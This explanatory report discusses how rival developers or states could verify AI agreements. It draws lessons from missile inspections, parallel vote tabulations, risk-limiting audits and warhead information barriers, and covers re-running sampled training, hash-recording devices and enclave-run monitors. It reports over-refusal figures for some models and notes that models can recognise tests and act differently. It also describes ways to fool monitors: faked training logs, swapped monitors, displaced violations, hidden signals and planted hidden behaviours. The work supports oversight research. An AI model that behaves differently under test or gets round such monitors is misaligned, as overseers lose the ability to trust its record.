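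Employees can also reveal what the records omit. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, partly because they have strong precedents and can cover many kinds of claim. An engineer at A who knows about an unlogged job is unlikely to mention it if doing so could end their career, so the deal would need something like the Declaration's ban on reprisals.

Scher and Thiergart also argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately, while chips that report their own location would probably need better protection against tampering first. This makes verification look more feasible in the near term, but only if the monitored party lets inspectors in.

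### Rivals who have examined each other

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, let the United States and the Soviet Union each station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The Americans went to Votkinsk in Russia, where a plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still producing the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a similar first stage.

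The American inspectors worked outside the factory, where they watched the gates, measured vehicles and examined any load large enough to contain a banned missile. They later used an X-ray machine to look at part of the missile inside its canister, and they could have a few canisters opened each year. In March 1990 the two sides argued over the X-ray machine, and several missiles left the plant unscanned before the two sides agreed on how to use it. American inspectors nevertheless stayed at Votkinsk until 2009, partly under a later treaty.

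These inspectors were much closer to agents of one party than to neutral observers. Washington could believe them because they were American, and Moscow accepted them because it had its own inspectors in Utah. The treaty also let them see only what they needed to check that no SS-20s were leaving the plant, which they could do without learning how it built the SS-25.

This kind of inspection is harder to apply to AI. A missile has to leave the factory through a gate, where inspectors can measure it, but a training run can stay in the building, and A can send the resulting file out through a cable. Inspectors could watch chips entering and leaving a data centre, but they would need other methods to learn what the chips were doing.

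AI developers have tried a modest form of mutual inspection. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

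Both companies reported some results that favoured their competitor, which is a reason to believe them. However, each examined only the other's outputs, and the models were already on sale. Both also stood to gain from looking responsible together. The access also depended on goodwill. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, although it said it would still allow safety evaluations.

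National AI institutes have worked together more regularly. The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. Several members of the international network of institutes have also run the same tests on the same models, partly to see how differences in method affect the scores. This helps them understand one another's results. But the members are mostly governments on friendly terms with one another, and China is not among them, so the exercises provide little evidence about whether rivals would accept the findings.

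The US government has also examined a rival's models without negotiating access, because the Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download its weights. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. When tested with a common technique for getting around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as evidence that American AI dominates. Readers in Beijing could reasonably treat it as a report by one side's agent, but unlike readers of METR's redacted assessment, they could download the models and test them independently.

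### What the US and China have agreed

The two governments have not agreed to anything like the inspections at Votkinsk. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, after the summit in Washington, they announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up the channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calling it the "AI Dialogue".

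An incident channel is useful in a crisis, but it isn't a means of verification because neither government gets to inspect anything. Each would hear about an incident when the other chose to report it, and silence could mean that nothing had happened, nobody had noticed, or officials had decided to keep quiet. As of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

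Supporters have a more limited purpose in mind. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that such a mechanism does not require the two sides to trust each other first. He thinks named contacts and agreed classes of incident could help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Earlier hotlines give some reason for doubt, since US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. Lim and Kok also point out that the plan doesn't involve the private sector, although companies would probably be the first to know about most incidents.

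IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a fuller arrangement, in which working groups include industry representatives and technical officials, and a joint review follows an incident. The review could be a first step towards verification if each side had to show evidence of what went wrong.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also involve sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods could help each government judge the other's test reports, but it would not show that a particular test had taken place. At the meeting, the two leaders agreed that AI should have "minimum guardrails", but Trump said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's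 *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). AsiaOne's account of the trip mentions no separate session of the AI dialogue. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Researchers have gone further than their governments. In a paper published on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih and colleagues group the ways of verifying claims about AI into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they treat as complementary. In the two-developer example, oversight could mean B's inspectors visiting A's data centre, proof could mean a cryptographic demonstration that A had not altered its logs, and infrastructure could mean hardware that records how A uses its chips. Each could compensate for a weakness in the others. For example, the cryptography can't detect a job that A never logged, but inspectors who count the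 chips might.

Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could research verification tools that both trust. The countries have good reason to do this early. If American engineers design a monitoring device alone, Chinese officials have to wonder what else it records, and American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese device. Joint development would let each side's engineers examine the design and try to break it before either government has to rely on it.

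### Which secrets access would expose

A has good reasons not to grant access as broad as article 12's. Anyone who copied its model weights would have the product itself. Its training methods could save a competitor months of work, and the size and timing of its jobs might reveal when its next model will appear. Its logs may also contain customers' private data. B's agent also has secrets, including unused test questions and its methods for spotting cheating, which A could exploit if it learned them.

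The two states have similar concerns. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) considers the argument that Chinese researchers will eventually discover most of the same technical secrets themselves. It accepts that there is some truth in this, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. METR's later estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled strengthens that argument. China may not want to reveal how many advanced chips it has or where it got them while the United States is restricting their sale. Washington tightened those restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance.

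RAND considers cooperation on non-technical subjects, such as risk-management frameworks, less likely to help Chinese AI development. That may well be true, but comparing frameworks would not let either government check whether the other was keeping a promise.

Restricting a monitor to a model's outputs still leaves some risk, because a competitor can train its own model on those outputs, a practice called distillation. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models in "malicious campaigns", and that China called the accusation groundless. But if rivals can already collect answers as ordinary customers, a monitor that sends a few thousand test questions adds little risk.

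Elections also have to keep each person's vote secret. Observers and party agents can watch officials seal the box, check voters' names and count the papers without learning who cast which vote. The Declaration's ban on confidentiality agreements is workable partly because the procedure already hides the one thing that has to stay private. AI agreements could likewise rely on promises that the parties can check without seeing the most valuable secrets. To enforce their deal, A and B mainly need to know about chips, the size of jobs and test records, and they do not need to know each other's training methods.

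Scher and Thiergart describe a check that would need even less information. Operators could divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a model's text answers, but not enough data for the groups to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would need to examine and monitor the hardware but would not need to see any code. The check would suit a data centre that only runs finished models, but would be useless for one where A is allowed to train.

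When A's code and data must stay confidential, the agreement could require the monitor to keep them private but always allow it to disclose what it asked to see, what A refused, and whether the refusal affected its verdict. METR kept part of this freedom when it reported on Anthropic's redactions. A broad nondisclosure agreement could remove it, and B would then be unable to tell whether the monitor had inspected A's system thoroughly or had seen only what A chose to show it.

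The objection is hardest to answer when the secret itself needs checking. To confirm that A tested the right model, for example, someone or something has to handle the weights. The parties could do this in a data centre that both trust or in a protected area of a chip, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand a well-resourced government.

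## Checking the monitor's result from a sample

A monitor with full access to A's records can still report the wrong answer, and B may be unable to tell. Repeating all of the monitor's work would be expensive. Election observers have a similar problem with official results, which combine counts from thousands of polling stations, so they check the counts from a random sample of stations.

### Parallel vote tabulation

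In many countries, officials count the ballots at each polling station, announce or post the figures there and send them to a central office. Someone could alter the figures on the way or while adding them up. A parallel vote tabulation looks for this by producing an independent estimate of the result. WFD's *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2025), a guide from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, describes a process along these lines:

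1. A non-partisan citizen group draws a random sample from the full list of polling stations, ideally by taking every Nth station in each electoral district. It keeps the chosen stations secret until election day.
2. An observer spends the whole day at each one, watches the count and records the figures.
3. The observers send their figures straight to the group, whose staff look for errors and missing reports.
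4. The group estimates each candidate's share of the national vote, calculates a margin of error and compares the estimate with the official result.

NDI's *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count*, from the National Democratic Institute, gives the basic formula for the margin of error:

margin of error = z × s / √n

Here n is the number of polling stations in the sample, s is the standard deviation of their results, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence or 2.58 for 99%. Using the number of voters for n would make the estimate look far too precise, because people who vote at the same station tend to vote alike.

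In Ghana's 2012 presidential election, CODEO (2012), a coalition of Ghanaian observer groups, received reports from 1,492 polling stations where 635,014 people had voted. If those voters had been a simple random sample of the country's voters, the margin of error would have been about 0.12 percentage points. But CODEO's margin of error for the vote share of the winner, John Mahama, was 1.33 points. The formula gives roughly that figure for 1,492 stations if Mahama's share had a standard deviation of 26 points across them.

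CODEO estimated Mahama's share at 51.38%, with a range of 50.05% to 52.71%. The official figure of 50.70% fell inside that range. A candidate in Ghana needs more than half the vote to avoid a runoff, and the low end of the range was barely above 50%. If the sample had given the official 50.70%, the range would have been 49.37% to 52.03%, and CODEO could not have ruled out a runoff. The 2024 election was easier to check. CODEO put Mahama at 56.9%, give or take 1.2 points, and the official figure was 56.55%, according to Ghana News Agency's *CODEO confirms presidential results, affirms accuracy* (2024).

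A matching estimate shows that nobody significantly changed the totals after the count, but not that the votes were legitimate. After Ghana's 2012 election, the losing party alleged in the Supreme Court that, among other things, some stations had recorded more votes than voters and some people had voted without a fingerprint check. The court dismissed the case. CODEO's totals could not have settled it, because any improper ballots would have been in both the official count and the sample. WFD warns that a parallel tabulation can lend legitimacy to a flawed election if observers look only at the numbers.

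### Risk-limiting audits

A parallel vote tabulation needs observers at polling stations on election day, whereas a risk-limiting audit checks a sample of the paper ballots afterwards. If the sample doesn't support the announced winner, the audit leads to a full hand count. Officials choose a risk limit beforehand, often 5% or 10%, which is the highest chance they will accept that the audit confirms a winner who actually lost. Colorado ran the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

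One common method is BRAVO, which Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012. Suppose the machines report that the winner of a two-candidate race got 55% of the vote, and the risk limit is 5%. Officials first list where every paper ballot is stored, then generate random numbers, typically by rolling dice in public, to decide which ballots to pull. They start with a score of 1. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 1.1, which is 55% divided by 50%, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. The audit confirms the winner once the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. In general, if the reported share is w, and the sample contains a ballots for the winner and b for the loser:

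score = (2w)^a × (2(1 − w))^b

If 330 of the first 600 ballots are for the reported winner, the score is 1.1^330 × 0.9^270, or about 20.2, and the officials can stop. If the score stays low, they keep drawing or count everything by hand, and the hand count replaces the machines' result.

The 5% guarantee holds because the score is unlikely to reach 20 if the announced winner did not win. In an exact tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.1 or 0.9, so the score stays the same on average. A score that starts at 1, never goes negative and does not rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the announced winner lost, the score falls on average, and the chance is even smaller.

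The number of ballots needed depends mainly on how close the race was, not on the size of the electorate.

| Winner's reported share | Average number of ballots to confirm a correct result at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|
| 60% | 150 |
| 55% | 600 |
| 52% | 3,800 |
| 51% | 15,000 |

When a race is very close, checking the result can require sampling so many ballots that a full count is simpler. In Georgia's 2020 presidential race, about 12,000 votes out of five million separated the candidates, and officials counted every ballot by hand.

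An audit can require far fewer ballots if the machines keep a record of how they read each one. Officials can then compare each sampled paper ballot with its record. In the 55% example, a sample of about 60 ballots would be enough if they all matched. This kind of audit is the closest election equivalent to re-running a sample of AI work.

### Software independence

The computer scientists Ronald Rivest and John Wack named the underlying principle "software independence" in 2006. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. A machine that stores votes only in its own memory fails, since a bug could change the votes and leave nothing to compare them with. A machine that scans paper ballots can pass, because a hand count would reveal the error.

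A paper record of votes is useful only if someone looks at it. *Observing Electronic Voting*, a Carter Center discussion paper (Stonestreet and Davis-Roberts, 2010), proposed that officials count the paper record to check the machines, or at least audit a random sample of it before announcing the result.

An AI monitor is also software and can reach a wrong verdict, so B should have a way to detect one. If the monitor reads A's logs, reports "compliant" and deletes everything, B can't check the verdict. B can have someone else check a sample if A has to keep the underlying records and the monitor has to list its finding for each job. B could then find a mistake without knowing whether a bug, a bad prompt or a compromised operator caused it.

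However, A's records are weaker evidence than paper ballots, because a voter can look at a ballot before casting it, but nobody outside A sees a training log when A's software writes it. The check therefore has to test whether the records match work that A's computers actually did.

### Re-running a sample of AI work

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. Developers regularly save the model's state so they can resume after a crash. Anyone with a saved state, the training data used next and the training code can repeat the steps that followed and check whether they lead to the next saved state.

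For A and B, the check could work like this:

1. A divides its work into short segments, records how each one started and ended, and publishes commitments to the records.
2. A and B generate a random number together. Each commits to a number of its own, then both reveal their numbers and add them, so neither can steer the total.
3. The total determines which segments A must open.
4. A machine that B trusts confirms that the opened records match the commitments, re-runs the segments and compares the results.

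Because A's records remain available, B can choose its sample after A has finished the work and can no longer change how it was done. This is an advantage over a parallel vote tabulation, where observers have to choose their stations before election day and hope the list doesn't leak.

If a share f of the segments breaks the rule, a single random check misses with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. So the chance of catching at least one violation is:

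1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of work that breaks the rule | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Reaching 95% confidence takes about 3/f checks. The total amount of work makes little difference as long as it is much larger than the sample, so checking a large data centre need not take more re-runs than checking a small one.

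In the earlier example, 10,000 chips supplied 7.2 million chip-hours a month, and a job counted as large if it used a million. If A disguised one such job as ordinary work, it would use about 14% of the month's chip-hours, and 20 random checks of equal-sized segments would have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. If the checks exposed the job whenever they hit it and never flagged honest work, a clean result would lower B's doubt from 30% to about 2%. B wouldn't need to trust the original monitor. But if A tampered with one brief stretch of training, for instance to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, 20 checks would almost certainly miss it.

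Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on a small scale in *SciCheck*. They trained three kinds of small neural network, stopping some runs early and faking the remaining records. They then re-ran ten random segments from each.

| Share of the run that was fake | Fakes that should pass, by the formula | Fakes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

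The results fit the formula fairly well. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to spot the fakes from statistics that the trainer reported about each step, but this barely beat guessing because the forger had copied the statistics from real training. Almost all of the ability to detect faked records therefore came from the re-runs. However, the largest of these networks had about 500,000 weights, far fewer than a modern language model, and the researchers tried only one way of faking a run.

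They also describe several ways to cheat. In their design, the trainer learns after each pass through the data which of its segments the verifier will check. Once the trainer knows all ten, it can safely fake the rest. The verifier can prevent this by drawing the sample only after the whole run, or by giving every segment the same independent chance of selection. A trainer could also submit honest segments from one run and the finished model from another. *OVIG* (2026), another scheme for checking training, links the segments in a chain by requiring each one to start from the committed state that ended the previous one. The final state in the chain should also match the finished model.

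A could secretly try many random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run, and keep one that gave a result it wanted. To limit this, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) includes a way for the trainer to commit to the seed in advance.

### A proposal for low-trust compute verification

To re-run A's computations, someone has to handle A's weights and data, and A won't simply send them to B. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, proposes a way around this for rival states. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The design doesn't rely on any chip that both states have to trust, because neither can be sure the other hasn't hidden something in it.

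Devices on the cables into and out of a group of AI chips would copy all the traffic, compute hashes (digital fingerprints) of it and send only the hashes to the relying state. The monitored state would keep the data and a list of which hashes belong to which jobs. It would also use a simple glass splitter to receive a copy of everything the devices send out, so that it can check they aren't leaking its secrets.

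The relying state would later pick fingerprints at random. The monitored state would enter the matching data into a sealed evaluation facility inside its own data centre. The facility would contain at least three small computing clusters, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. Each cluster would check the data against the fingerprints, repeat the computation and check for breaches of the agreement. The clusters would release an answer only if their results matched, and by default the answer would reveal almost nothing beyond which fingerprints had passed.

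Missing or altered data would count as a failed check. A computation that didn't repeat correctly would lead to an investigation, since the cause could be cheating or a technical fault.

All of this depends on physical security. Guards, cameras and sensors would have to monitor the outer perimeter, the cables to the recording devices, who enters the data centre and what equipment they touch. They would also need to detect radio or sound signals that could carry data out. Inspectors from both sides would examine random samples of the splitters and other simple parts. The evaluation facility would need the strictest protection, because it would hold the monitored state's secrets alongside equipment that its rival controls.

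Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep hidden signals from the main data centre below a few thousand bits per second than to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a trillion-byte model file would take about 250 years. But text is much smaller, so a model running in secret could still send out answers for a few users.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe the recording device in more detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The device would also randomise or remove technical details of the traffic, such as its exact timing, that someone could use to hide a message. They estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret job out of the cluster, though it would not stop the job from running.

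The system is still a design, and it suits agreements about running finished models better than agreements about training. A group of a few hundred chips that runs finished models could have its own monitored boundary. For training, the boundary might have to surround an entire cluster, or the devices would have to handle the much heavier traffic between chips. The deal between A and B concerns training, so it is one of the harder cases.

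### Work that the sample cannot reach

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared computing from finding undeclared computing. Re-running a sample checks only declared work, so it can't reveal a job that A left out of its records.

One response is to sample the chips too. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips save fingerprints of the models they are training at random moments, and that inspectors physically examine a random sample of chips. It estimates that, with ten million chips in the world, a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10^25 operations within 30 days would require about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Frontier training runs have since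 grown larger, making each one easier to catch, but more powerful chips have made it harder. The inspectors would still need a complete list of chips to sample from.

If the monitored party knows where the monitor isn't looking, it can move violations there. The political scientist Nahomi Ichino and the economist Matthias Schündeln measured this in a field experiment in Ghana in 2008, when party agents were suspected of helping ineligible people register to vote. They randomly chose constituencies to receive observers, then randomly chose areas within them for the observers to visit. Registration grew about one-sixth less in the observed areas than in unobserved areas of the same constituencies. But some of the deterred registrations seemed to have moved to nearby areas without observers.

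Displacement makes observers look more effective than they are. Suppose two neighbouring areas would each have had 100 improper registrations. An observer keeps 20 out of the first area, but 10 of those move to the second. The areas now have 80 and 110, a gap of 30, although the total has fallen by only 10. Ichino and Schündeln could detect displacement because they could also compare against whole constituencies without observers.

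Parties may also switch tactics. Joseph Asunka and colleagues studied Ghana's 2012 election and found that observers reduced fraud and violence at the polling stations they watched. However, fraud moved to unobserved stations in areas that one party dominated, and violence moved to them in competitive areas.

A could similarly move a forbidden job from a monitored data centre to one that the deal doesn't cover, or pay a cloud company to run it. A random draw after the fact prevents such moves only among the sites and records included in the draw, so B should also watch for unusual growth just outside the monitored area, such as a jump in A's spending on rented computing.

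A could also hide a violation inside declared work. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an open problem. A segment might repeat perfectly and still not match its label, so the evaluator has to work out what the computation was for as well as whether it happened.

### Re-runs that don't match exactly

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. AI chips split calculations into many parallel pieces, and the order of addition can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor who repeats a computation on a different kind of processor may get a slightly different result even if the original was correct. In language models, a tiny difference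 can change one word and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with the usual randomness switched off, and produced 80 different outputs.

These differences could make the result of a large sample unreliable. If honest work fails to match just 0.1% of the time, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. They have the same chance of catching at least one real violation if 0.1% of the work contains violations.

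Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by allowing some variation. The verifier uses the same random seed as the provider and compares each token (a word or part of a word) with what its own copy of the model would have produced. More than 98% of tokens match exactly. The verifier then checks whether the mismatches are larger or more common than usual. With 300 tokens, this method almost perfectly distinguished the correct model from a cheaper, compressed version.

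If the check allows any variation, however, A could use it to hide messages in a model's answers, or could blame a real mismatch on rounding. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that most of the variation disappears if the operator records the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips and how many requests were processed together. With these held fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except when the software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. An emulator on ordinary processors also reproduced the results of several types of Nvidia chip.

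Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 samples a day from a large model would need the raw computing power of only a few server processors, or at least ten times that with emulation overhead. If 0.1% of the work were falsely reported, that many samples would have a 96% chance of catching it. If the match is exact, B no longer has to argue with A about how much error is normal.

The experiments only ran finished models on Nvidia chips. Training more often uses operations whose order varies, although developers can choose repeatable alternatives. Without these, results can vary between runs, as they did for one of the three types of network in the SciCheck tests. The verifier therefore had to allow larger errors for that type, and it accepted a segment in which only 35 of the 50 steps were real. It also wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs of that type, but none of the other two.

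### Models that recognise a test

Re-running a safety test can confirm that A reported the score correctly, but not that the model behaves the same way outside the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed repeated laboratory tests for years because their software recognised the test conditions and turned the emissions controls fully on. Researchers found higher emissions when they tested the cars on the road.

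AI models can detect similar clues. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real use much better than chance, although not as well as people. A model might behave differently when tested even if nobody at A intended it to.

A sample of past use is harder to game than a test. If A commits to records of its model's real conversations before B randomly chooses which ones to check, the model has already acted and had no special test to recognise. But the sample contains only situations that have come up. If the model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, B would need to check about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it, and a trigger that nobody has used yet won't appear at all. So B still needs to test deliberately for rare but serious dangers.

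### Verdicts that rest on judgement

Some monitoring questions have no exact answer to reproduce. For example, the monitor might have to decide whether A's safety test was "adequate", or whether two training jobs were part of one project. An AI model or a human expert might answer such questions differently when asked again.

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) considers AI processes whose steps don't repeat exactly. A single re-run can't separate a false record from ordinary variation, since either a genuine or a false record may look normal or unusual by chance. The proposed solution is to repeat the step several times, measure how far each answer is from the recorded one, and accept the record if the median distance is below an agreed threshold. Two checkers can still reach opposite conclusions about a case near the threshold. More repetitions measure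 the median more precisely but don't resolve this, because the parties still have to agree on how much difference is too much.

Repeating the monitor's run exactly doesn't test whether its judgement was right. If the monitor consistently interprets "large" in A's favour, re-running the same model with the same prompt will reproduce the mistake, so B needs a different judge to check the interpretation.

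The parties could check a random sample of the monitor's verdicts, as in a parallel vote tabulation, rather than do an exact recount. They could draw 400 verdicts and give the same evidence to a panel that both accept, without showing it the monitor's answers. If the panel disagreed with 20 of the verdicts, the estimated disagreement rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. B could also check whether the monitor had mostly favoured A in those 20 cases. These results would help B judge how far to trust the monitor in general, but they would not settle a dispute over one particular job.

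## Proving which monitor ran without revealing secrets

Neither company wants the other to run the monitor. If it runs on B's computers, B can read A's logs. If it runs on A's computers, the logs stay private, but A can replace the monitor with a program that always prints "compliant" or feed the genuine monitor a false set of logs. Even if A and B have agreed on a fair monitor, they may still have little reason to believe the report.

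Even a modest suspicion that A swapped the monitor makes a clean report less reassuring. In the earlier figures, B started with a 30% doubt about A. If B thinks there is a 20% chance of a swap, a clean report lowers that doubt only to about 11%, just above the point where B stops waiting. If A can prove which program ran, and this cuts that chance to 2%, a clean report lowers B's doubt to about 5%.

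### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem before AI developers did. Suppose a state has promised to dismantle some warheads, and an inspector wants to know whether a sealed container holds a real one. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a radiation detector could provide good evidence, but the full measurement would also reveal details of the weapon's design. Neither side can easily trust the other's detector, because the host has to worry about what the inspector's would record and the inspector has to worry that the host's would pass anything.

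The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows inspectors only an agreed result. A detector takes the full measurement, a small computer compares it with an agreed standard, and a green or red light shows whether it passed. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002. One of their standards required no more than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239, which is typical of weapons material. A device can also compare each item with a reference warhead. This is harder to fool with a plain lump of plutonium, but inspectors first need a reference they believe is genuine.

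The host and the inspector both have to trust the device, and designing it together helps. Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007, so engineers from each country could question the other's choices. They also ran an exercise in which Britain played the inspector and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear power. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon.

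Simple parts leave fewer places to hide something. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University built a warhead inspection device around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II computer. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, and nobody making one in the 1970s had a reason to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later.

The inspector can also choose at random among copies. Suppose the host brings ten identical devices, and the inspector picks one to measure the warhead and four to take home and dismantle. If the host has rigged five of the ten, there is about a 98% chance that the inspector takes home at least one of them. If the host has rigged only one, there is a 40% chance that the inspector takes it home and a 10% chance that it is used to measure the warhead. The inspector can't take home the device that made the measurement, because it may still contain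 the secret.

No treaty has yet relied on information barriers to verify that a state dismantled its warheads. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems that states have widely used. But those systems mostly track nuclear material, count missiles or detect test explosions, so their record is weak evidence that information barriers would work.

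An AI monitor can't run on a 1970s processor. It needs chips with billions of transistors and a large amount of software, and no inspector can check either by eye. Its advantage over a radiation detector is that software can be copied exactly. If both companies have inspected one copy, a matching fingerprint proves that another copy is identical.

### Running the monitor in an enclave

An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. Intel and AMD build enclaves into server processors, and Nvidia has extended the protection to its AI chips. The main customers are companies that want to use a cloud provider's computers without showing the provider their data. While an enclave runs, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key.

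The chip also derives a private signing key from secrets that the manufacturer built in. It uses this key to sign an attestation, a statement of which program it is running. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties that distrust each other can use these features. For A and B, the procedure would look roughly like this:

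1. Both companies inspect everything that will run: the operating system, the monitor's code, the model file, the prompt and the decision threshold. Each builds the software from its source code and calculates the fingerprints it expects to see.
2. One of them starts an enclave, on its own machine or a rented one, and loads the software. The chip and each layer of software take a fingerprint of the next layer before it starts.
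3. A and B each send the enclave a fresh random number. The chip signs an attestation containing the fingerprints, the random number and a new public key. Only the enclave holds the matching private key.
4. Both companies check the signature and compare the fingerprints with their own. If even one word of the prompt has changed, the fingerprints won't match and they stop.
5. A encrypts its logs with the enclave's public key and sends them in. B does the same with any secret test questions. The monitor checks A's logs against the commitments that A published earlier.
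6. The monitor runs, and only "compliant" or "violation" comes out, along with a signed record of the program and the input fingerprints. The enclave then shuts down and its keys disappear.

The random number stops A from showing B an old attestation from a day when the right monitor was running. The new public key stops A from pairing a genuine attestation with a different machine, since only the attested enclave can decrypt the logs.

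The companies should also agree on how many questions the enclave will answer. A one-word answer reveals very little, but B could learn the size of A's largest job by repeatedly asking whether it was above or below some figure. With twenty answers, B could identify one value out of about a million.

The procedure gets harder if the code is secret too. A developer may not want a rival to read the software that runs its model, but the rival has to know that this software won't copy the test questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues suggest that the developer redact the sensitive parts, while the enclave checks that the hidden code uses only functions on an approved list. These functions can do arithmetic, for example, but can't open a network connection, so the rival knows that the hidden code can't send anything out, even without knowing what it calculates.

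### Tests with enclaves so far

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step protocol for safety tests, along with a prototype. In the first step, which is optional, the developer sends its model into an enclave, which compresses it and attests that the compressed version came from the original. In the second, the auditor sends test code and questions to the enclave, which runs them on the model, and a public log records the score with fingerprints of the model and the test. In the third, an enclave serves the model to users. Before answering, it checks that the model's fingerprint matches the public log, so users can confirm they are talking to the model the auditor tested.

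The third step addresses B's suspicion that A tested one model and released another. One weakness is that the prototype had to use a compressed model, because its enclaves had no access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. On a general knowledge test, a compressed version of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 51.4% of questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. A safety score for the compressed model might therefore be somewhat wrong for the full one.

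The prototype was also slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction and conclusion put the enclave's cost at 21.7 times the GPU's, but by the paper's own prices, that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU.

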